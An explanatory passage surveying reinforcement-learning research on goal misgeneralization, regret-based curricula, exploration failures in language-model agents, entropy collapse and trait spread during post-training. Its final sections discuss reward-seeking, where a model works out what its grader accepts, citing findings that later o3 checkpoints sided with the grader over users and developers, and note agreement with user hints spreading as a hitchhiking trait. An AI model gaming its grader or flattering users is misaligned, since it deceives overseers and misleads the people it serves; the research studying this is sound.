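Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many unusual levels training needs. In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, meaning one that leads to much the same behavior in most training levels. They divide levels into two kinds:

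- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. This is the case when the cheese is in the corner. It is also the case when walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, because every policy then earns zero.
- A level is distinguishing, by an amount C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. Most levels with the cheese away from the corner are of this kind.

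Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β their share in deployment, when people use the trained agent. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. When α = 0, the task is fully underspecified, which is one of the three reasons a heuristic survives.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

Ordinary training tries to maximize the average return over the training levels, V(π, training), where π is the policy. Let returns run from 0 to 1, and suppose that training may stop up to ε short of the best possible average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and satisfies both

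V(π, training) ≥ V(best, training) − ε

V(π, deployment) < V(best, deployment) − βC.

The proof starts with the non-distinguishing levels, where a policy that pursues the proxy goal does as well as possible. The policy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and these levels make up a share α of training, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it can lose more than C in a share β of the levels.

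Their other theorem replaces average return with regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level θ and the return the policy earns there:

G(π, θ) = V(best, θ) − V(π, θ).

Training now looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible, an objective called minimax regret. If training gets within ε of this minimum, then

V(π, deployment) ≥ V(best, deployment) − ε,

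whatever α and β are. The mouse sees the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every level and has no regret anywhere. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore also on average over any mix of levels.

Here is an example with α = 1% and β = 90%. To keep it simple, a mouse earns 1 if it reaches the cheese, however long that takes:

| | Goes to the corner | Goes to the cheese |
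|---|---|---|
| Return with the cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 |
| Return with the cheese elsewhere | 0 | 1 |
| Average return in training | 0.99 | 1 |
| Average return in deployment | 0.10 | 1 |
| Largest regret in any level | 1 | 0 |

If ε is 0.02, maximizing the average return could produce either the mouse that goes to the cheese or the one that goes to the corner. Minimizing the largest regret rules out the corner mouse, and any policy it allows earns at least 0.98 in deployment. Raising α to 10% would also rule out the corner mouse, because its training average would fall to 0.90. But maximizing the average return would still allow a mouse that misses the cheese in a fifth of the distinguishing levels, because that mouse averages 0.98 in training.

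The theorem about average return proves only that training could end with the proxy goal. The network and the training method determine whether it does. The theorem about regret uses a much stricter ε, because a mouse that ignores the cheese in even one level has a largest regret of 1. This theorem assumes that training meets the stricter standard and that the deployment levels are available in training. If the method for choosing levels finds only levels whose regret is within 0.05 of the largest, the guaranteed return in the example drops from 0.98 to 0.93.

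Choosing the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret doesn't work, because the return is lowest where walls cut off the cheese and no policy can learn anything. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, about 80% of the selected levels were unsolvable in most runs, compared with about 18% of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

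### Three ways to choose training levels

The experiments compare three methods, all of which use PPO to update the policy:

- **Domain randomization** draws every training level at random from a fixed distribution, which corresponds to maximizing the average return.
- **Prioritized level replay** (PLR) keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret, here 4,096 of them. It alternates between testing new random levels for the store and replaying stored ones. In the version used here, the agent learns only from replayed levels.
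- **ACCEL** (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) also makes random edits to the levels it has just replayed, such as adding or removing a wall. It stores the edited levels if their estimated regret is high.

PLR and ACCEL are unsupervised environment design methods, which adapt the training levels to the agent. If the mouse always goes to the corner, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods should replay those levels more often.

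Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return in each level. For the mazes, the researchers could compute it exactly from the shortest path to the cheese. They also tested an estimate of regret that works in any environment. It subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return the agent has ever earned there.

### Results in three grid worlds

Each world is a 13 × 13 grid in which every free position becomes a wall with probability 25%. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key.

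| World | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | go to the corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | go to the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

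With smaller shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels, they had the necessary skills but pursued the wrong goal, going to the corner or the dish, or collecting keys they didn't need.

The regret-based methods usually succeeded with fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But maps of 122 cheese positions in a single maze showed isolated spots where agents from several methods missed the cheese.

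In these experiments, ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could make more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not create the first one. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese freely or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original training set had no distinguishing levels.

PLR and ACCEL took about twice as long to train as domain randomization because they play extra levels to estimate regret. In Cheese on a Dish, longer training let domain randomization gradually learn the true goal when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, but this took more than 200 million steps. When the share was lower, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

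The thresholds of 1% and 10% apply to these particular networks and inputs. In Cheese on a Dish, the input included the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to strengthen the proxy goal. When both appeared once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares.

### Poor regret estimates in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own results. This estimate can't reflect a missed opportunity in a level where the agent has never had a good result.

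Suppose a mouse could open three chests in each of two levels. In an ordinary level, its best result is three chests and it now averages two, so its estimated regret is 1. In a level with many keys and few chests, it wanders around collecting keys, has never opened more than one chest, and averages 0.8. Its estimated regret is 0.2, but its true regret is 2.2. The algorithm therefore prioritizes the ordinary level, where the mouse has less to learn.

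Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this is what happened. A mouse often finds several chests by chance when there are ten, but rarely when there are three. ACCEL was probably affected more than PLR because it also edits the levels it mistakenly selects, which produces more levels like them. ACCEL did well in the same world when it used exact regret. Calculating exact regret meant comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for every level, which is feasible only because the world is so simple.

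### When the guarantee applies

The designer doesn't have to know the proxy goal in advance, but must be able to generate levels in which it fails. For CoinRun, the level generator must be able to put the coin somewhere other than the end. A simulator or a learned model of the environment might provide such levels. If pursuing the proxy goal also achieves the true goal in every available level, regret-based training won't favor the true goal either.

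The reward must also be correct in these rare levels. If it isn't, selecting levels with high regret may train the agent on the error more often.

The guarantee is also weaker if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two levels look identical, but one requires a left turn and the other a right turn, and a wrong turn earns nothing. No policy can keep its regret below 0.5 in both. A policy with a regret of 0.5 in every other level would still be optimal by the minimax standard, although it could do much better in those levels.

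A level-selection method may also keep returning to such pairs after the agent has learned all it can from them. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this regret stagnation. They also gave the first proof that a regret-based method converges. Earlier guarantees applied only if training reached an equilibrium. Their algorithm adjusts the probability of each level in a fixed set and uses an entropy bonus to keep the levels varied. It provably reaches a policy where the gradient of the worst-case objective is almost zero. But that policy could be only a local optimum, so the proof doesn't ensure the small worst-case regret that Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume.

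### Better scores for training levels

Many researchers now score levels by learnability instead of regret. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p). This is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability because common regret estimates correlate poorly with it. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions a related criticism, that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are rare. *PACE* (2026) instead measures how much the policy's parameters change when the agent trains on a level.

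In Monette and colleagues' experiments, which score worked best depended on the task. With exact regret, their method was clearly the most robust in the hardest solvable mazes. In XLand-Minigrid, a harder set of grid tasks, it beat earlier methods only when it used learnability as the score.

Learnability has the same weakness in detecting goal misgeneralization as the estimate that failed in Keys and Chests. If a mouse always goes to the corner and never finds cheese elsewhere, its success rate p is zero in exactly the levels that would correct it, so those levels get a learnability score of zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested whether selecting for learnability prevents goal misgeneralization.

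In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) looked for a better regret estimate, using mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, but in a few it has to fetch the key first. PLR did extremely badly on those few with the two usual regret estimates, and selecting for learnability also did poorly.

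Their estimate uses the critic's predictions to compare the agent's best prospects during a stretch of play with its prospects at the end. A large drop suggests that the agent wasted a good opportunity. This estimate made PLR much better at finding hard levels. However, the critic may be too optimistic about unsolvable levels, so the method gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. It would therefore still not help a mouse that never finds the cheese away from the corner.

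Mead and colleagues also trained a second network to build each maze while the agent explores it. This network gets feedback on each new part of the maze instead of a single score at the end. It did best in the mazes with keys. Its lead widened when the training mazes grew from 13 × 13 to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21, where random generation rarely produces a useful level. Training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

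Useful levels become even rarer when the instructions vary too. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) paired random instructions with random mazes, which often produced impossible tasks, such as opening a red door in a maze without doors. Agents trained by domain randomization solved almost nothing, while those trained with PLR and ACCEL did far better. ACCEL did about as well even when it started from single rooms with one object and one-step instructions and created all the harder tasks by editing.

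A good selection of levels doesn't help if the network has become hard to train. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on physics puzzles of three sizes. On the largest puzzles, PLR kept prioritizing levels that the agent rarely solved. Over the same period, the network's weights grew and its critic got worse at distinguishing promising situations from poor ones.

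The researchers then limited the size of the weights and made the critic predict probabilities for ranges of values instead of a single value. Together, these changes improved results with PLR, ACCEL and a method that selects for learnability, without changing how any of them chose levels. For PLR on the largest puzzles, most of the gain came from limiting the weights. The experiments don't establish that growing weights caused the original decline.

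### Which goal an agent learns when the reward can't decide

If no training level distinguishes between two goals, which one the agent pursues depends on the network and on what it learned before. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent had learned to go to a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape.

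*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained 96 of these agents a second time, usually with a different target object but in a few cases with the same one. Finally, they had every agent choose between the objects in 276 different pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than color, although nothing in the reward favored it.

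The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A model that gave each object a single score per agent correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairings not used to fit the model. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. If both goals were red, the agent came to value red more and learned less about the new shape. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change what the agent preferred at the end.

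Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from the training history alone. Their model uses a few variables to represent how strongly an agent values each feature, and adjusts them in whichever direction would raise the training reward. If the agent can already reach the goal by following redness, learning the shape would add little reward.

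## Language-model agents that stop exploring

An agent that already earns reward by following one cue gains little from learning another. Language-model agents have this problem when they must gather information before answering. Training can raise their scores by improving their first guess without making them any better at gathering information.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this information self-locking in their paper *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*. One of their tasks, MediQ, works like a medical consultation. The agent reads a short description of a patient and a question with several possible answers. It then asks the patient, played by another language model, for more facts, and adjusts its confidence in each answer as it goes. The only reward comes at the end, for choosing the right answer.

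The agent needs to ask informative questions and make use of the replies. Zou and colleagues measured the first skill by the number of new clinical facts each question brought out, and the second by how far a reply moved the agent's confidence towards the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, with PPO. Its reward rose, but it got only slightly better at using replies, and its questions became no more informative.

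### Two skills that depend on each other

Suppose an agent gets 40% of cases right from the description alone, and 90% if it asks a useful question and also uses the reply. If it asks well with probability q and uses replies with probability u, its success rate is 0.4 + 0.5qu:

| Asks useful questions | Uses the replies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 40.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 42.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 42.5% |
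| 50% | 50% | 52.5% |

Improving either skill alone adds 2 points, while improving both adds 12. This epistasis between skills is milder than sign epistasis because neither improvement ever lowers the reward, so the agent isn't stuck at a local optimum. But when both skills are weak, improving one raises the reward so little that noise can easily hide the gain.

Zou and colleagues confirmed that poor use of replies hides the value of good questions. They kept the agent's questions the same but replaced its confidence updates with hand-written rules or a stronger model's updates. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more closely with the reward.

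They also replaced all the patient's replies with "Unknown":

| MediQ agent | Normal replies | Only "Unknown" | Contribution of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| after training | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |

Training added 25 points when the patient revealed nothing and 19.75 when the patient replied normally. The agent had become better at answering without the patient's help, and it stuck more firmly to its initial judgment. A better first guess makes the problem worse because it leaves less to gain from asking and listening. If the guess in the example above improves from 40% to 60%, the most that asking and listening can add falls from 50 points to 30.

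Zou and colleagues prove a version of this under several assumptions about how reward depends on the agent's beliefs. When an agent is weak at both asking questions and using the replies, one update can improve its questions by at most an amount proportional to its current ability to use replies. The limit on how much an update can improve its use of replies depends on its current level in both skills. An agent that starts out weak at both therefore needs at least a certain number of updates to escape this state, though the theorem doesn't imply that it stays there forever.

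### Giving credit to single questions

Their remedy, AREW, labels individual steps as helpful or unhelpful:

1. A question gets +1 if the reply reveals something new and −1 if it doesn't.
2. A change in the agent's confidence gets +1 if it moves towards the right answer and −1 if it moves away.
3. The program raises the advantage of the steps with +1 and lowers that of the steps with −1, so that the adjustments within each attempt add up to zero.

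If an attempt contains two useful questions and three useless ones, each useful one gains λ/2 and each useless one loses λ/3, where λ sets the strength of the correction. The final reward stays the same. The adjustments add up to zero, so the agent can't accumulate credit just by asking more questions, the way the bicycle program accumulated its bonus by riding in circles.

These are the success rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four of the tasks. In the preference tasks, the agent has to work out what a user values by asking them to compare items. In the troubleshooting task, it has to ask questions to diagnose a user's technical problem.

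| Task | Before training | PPO | PPO, questions labeled | PPO, both skills labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| preferences, two attributes per question | 15.0% | 24.0% | 46.0% | 49.3% |
| preferences, three attributes per question | 10.0% | 18.3% | 32.0% | 80.3% |
| MediQ | 39.0% | 50.5% | 57.3% | 61.3% |
| troubleshooting, hard version | 13.3% | 21.3% | 36.0% | 42.3% |

Labeling only the questions also improved the agent's use of replies, which fits the idea that each skill had been limiting the other. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small model, improved as well. Self-locking also appeared with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards, so more attempts alone didn't solve the problem.

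According to the theory, imperfect labels help as long as they are right more than half the time, counting the steps that affect training most more heavily. When Zou and colleagues flipped labels at random in the task with three attributes, success fell from 80.3% to 40.0% with 10% of labels flipped, but was 65.0% with 20% flipped. With half flipped, the labels contain no information, yet the agent still reached 30.3%, compared with 18.3% for ordinary PPO. Either results vary a lot between runs, or random changes in credit help by themselves.

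Confidence labels also require knowing the right answer during training, and practical tasks may need other signals. In a telephone-support benchmark, an agent can fix a fault with its own tools or tell the customer what to do. Under ordinary PPO, a 14-billion-parameter model increasingly left repairs to the customer instead of using its own tools. This solved some cases quickly, but cases that needed the agent's tools remained hard. With AREW, the model used its own tools more, and its average reward after 70 training steps was 0.50, compared with 0.20 under ordinary PPO.

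### Stating the right choice and making another

A multi-armed bandit is the simplest test of exploration. The agent faces several buttons, and each gives a random reward that varies around its own fixed average. The agent doesn't know the averages, so it has to use some presses to find out which button is best.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on such problems. Each model could press 50 times and saw the results of its earlier presses. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried only 40% of them on average, and the other two tried 65%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried 45%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses and kept to the best one they had found.

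For comparison, Schmied and colleagues used UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each button's average payoff. A standard version scores a button as

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number for that button. Suppose that after 20 presses, one button has paid 0.5 on average over 15 presses and another has paid 0.3 over five. A greedy agent presses the first. UCB gives them scores of 1.13 and 1.39 and presses the second, because five presses are weak evidence. It tries every button once before it uses these scores.

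The largest model could usually calculate which button this method recommended, but it usually didn't press it. Schmied and colleagues asked the model to write out UCB, calculate the scores and then act on them. Its calculation identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried.

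The smallest model used a cruder heuristic. If one button appeared very often in its history, the model pressed that button 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time but was still greedy.

Reinforcement learning made the smallest model explore somewhat more. The share of buttons it tried fell early in training, but after 30,000 updates it was 12 percentage points above its starting level, and total reward had also improved. Adding 1 to the reward for each press of an untried button raised the share from 50% to 70%. The model could earn this bonus only once per button, just as a program in Avida could earn each speed factor only once.

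The models improved most when they tried every button once at the start. The largest model then did almost as well as UCB, so it could already judge the evidence but hadn't been collecting enough of it. Training the smallest model to imitate recorded UCB runs also brought it close to UCB.

These were fairly small models from 2024, and the game lasted only 50 presses. Greedy choice can be right when little time remains. With 20 buttons, the two larger models lost less reward than UCB, because UCB had few presses left to benefit from its exploration.

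### How training uses up its own randomness

Training on rewards can also make a model explore less than it did before. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes a feedback loop like the one that stalled the robot arm. As training reinforces successful answers, the model tries fewer alternatives.

Suppose a model can approach a problem in two ways and makes eight attempts per training step:

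| Probability of the usual approach | Entropy of the choice | Chance that at least one attempt uses the other approach |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.06 | 8% |

In entropy collapse, an agent's choices lose their randomness. If the agent comes to pick one approach 99% of the time, it rarely tries the other, so training has few chances to reinforce the other approach even if it is better.

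Rewarding an answer can lower or raise entropy. In the second row, raising the probability of the usual approach from 90% to 95% lowers entropy from 0.33 to 0.20, but raising that of the rare approach from 10% to 20% increases it to 0.50. Successful attempts consist mostly of tokens that were already likely, so rewarding them usually lowers entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies tokens with positive advantages, the ones that training reinforces, as the main cause of entropy collapse. It also finds that a model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to its accuracy as entropy collapses.

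Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple relation between a model's test score R and its entropy H:

R = b − a × eᴴ.

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.6, for example, the score rises from 33% to 44% as entropy falls from 1 to 0.5, and can reach only 50% when entropy falls to zero. Cui and colleagues concluded that the model gains performance by losing entropy, and that one can estimate the final score early in training. *R^3* (2026) cites their work for the finding that entropy collapses early and performance then levels off.

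The relation describes runs in which nobody intervened to preserve entropy. It doesn't prove that low entropy causes the score to level off, because a model that has learned all it can from its problems would also have a flat score and little randomness. A better test is whether preserving entropy lets the score rise further.

The obvious ways to preserve variety have limits. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that sampling answers at a higher temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common, only delays the collapse. Other methods change the limits that PPO places on each update, or penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. *R^3* cites research in which a few tokens, at points where the reasoning could branch, had most of the influence on its variety. An entropy bonus adds randomness to all tokens instead, which has the same drawback as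 it did for the robot arm.

### New abilities, or old ones made more likely?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) examines whether RLVR teaches models anything new or mainly concentrates probability on answers they could already give. It compares models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with many attempts.

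An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| success rate on problem A | 50% | 95% |
| success rate on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| average with 1 attempt | 26% | 47.5% |
| average with 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has almost doubled the average score by favoring an approach that works on A, but the model has lost its rare solutions to B. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning came from the original models and remained within the original models' limits.

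*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) objects to the measure, arguing that a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. It counts a solution only if the reasoning is correct too. A lucky guess also becomes more likely with more attempts. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including it.

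In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that after prolonged training on varied tasks, a model solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many times it tried. This is evidence against a fixed limit on what training can add, but it doesn't show that ordinary, shorter training has the same effect.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in one sense training only reweights texts. But if a correct solution has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, nobody will ever see it, and raising that to 90% gives the model a new ability for all practical purposes. Rubin and Ringel's transformers started with random weights and learned to multiply long chains of symbols. The dispute is therefore about whether training can reach such solutions through steps that each earn some reward.

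What the model learns before reinforcement learning affects those steps. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared sets of worked solutions used in this earlier stage. When the sets were the same size, models trained on more varied solution methods could solve a wider range of problems after reinforcement learning, including problems harder than any in either stage of training.

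A model prepared in this way had slightly lower average accuracy before reinforcement learning, but on more problems it got some attempts right and others wrong. GRPO can only learn from problems with such mixed results, because it scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem. A model that solves every problem half the time gets mixed results in 99% of groups of eight attempts, while a model with the same accuracy that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest gets them in none.

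### When every attempt earns zero

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success; at 0.1%, fewer than 1% do. If no attempt ever succeeds, all rewards are equal and GRPO leaves the model unchanged, however many groups it samples, so the model stays on a plateau like the one in Needle.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this situation in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*. Their model had to find a path through a graph, and at first it never succeeded. They tried methods that offer more frequent rewards, encourage variety or assign credit to single steps, but none got training started. Adding easier examples of the same task did, and the model eventually solved the hard ones too.

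*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports using partial credit to teach models to solve programming problems that they had failed in every sampled attempt. Training first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, and later only for passing them all. After a long period with almost no complete solutions, the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The models could then combine the skills they had learned, but they still had trouble with problems that required a qualitatively different approach.

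Partial credit therefore worked on one task but not the other. A program that passes half the tests may already contain parts of the solution, but being partly right about a path doesn't necessarily teach a model how to search a graph. Easier examples avoid this problem because the model can earn a reward for the full procedure from the beginning. The curricula for chains of symbols had the same advantage. In both experiments, the model couldn't start learning from the final reward alone, so its failure under that reward didn't show what it could learn.

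### How traits spread during training

A model's answers have many traits that the reward doesn't measure, such as a tendency to agree with the user. These traits can spread if they often occur in successful answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. If s measures the trait in an answer and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before, then

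change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is positive if answers that become more likely tend to have more of the trait. Suppose half a model's answers are correct, and an update makes these 10% more likely and the wrong ones 10% less likely. If 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones agree with a hint from the user, agreement rises from 60% to 62%. The reward depended only on correctness, but agreement also rose because correct answers agreed with the hint more often.

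Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with hints, which were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then measured how much wrong hints changed its answers. Over 100 updates, the sum of the covariances closely followed the measured change.

The equation is true by definition for traits of this kind, so the match mainly shows that samples give accurate estimates of its terms. Because the equation requires the answer probabilities after the update, it explains a change that has already happened. Predicting the next change requires a theory of which answers training will favor.

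In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose trait selection decomposition, a framework for such pressures. It predicts that more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, given the same amount of compute. One such strategy may be reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will accept and tries to produce it.

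If 10,000 training updates all use one kind of task, a heuristic for that task benefits from all of them. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each task-specific heuristic benefits from only 100, while a strategy that works on every task can still improve with all 10,000. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the same reason why training might favor a single goal that applies everywhere.

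*Physics of RL* works this out in a toy model. Let p be the probability that the model reasons about its reward, A its average reward when it does so, and B its average reward otherwise. Its overall reward is pA + (1 − p)B, and the gradient changes the log-odds of reward-seeking in proportion to

p(1 − p)(A − B).

With A = 0.6 and B = 0.3, this push is 250 times stronger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.001. So a rare strategy spreads slowly at first, and if special heuristics raise B to the level of A in the meantime, the push disappears. More varied tasks slow the growth of B when these heuristics don't carry over from one task to another. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to become the main strategy.

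The toy model assumes that reasoning about reward helps at first and carries over well between tasks. Either assumption could be wrong, and the same argument applies to harmless general skills such as arithmetic. The evidence from real models is also mixed. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader and its users or developers wanted different things. Later versions sided with the grader more often. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it counts against assuming that RLVR always produces reward-seekers.

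More varied training helped the mouse in the maze because some levels separated the cheese from the corner. No training task can penalize reward-seeking in this way, because a skilled reward-seeker earns the most reward available on every task and so has zero regret. The reward-seeker's answers look the same as those of a model that pursues the intended task when the grader is right, and it earns more than that model when the grader accepts a wrong answer.
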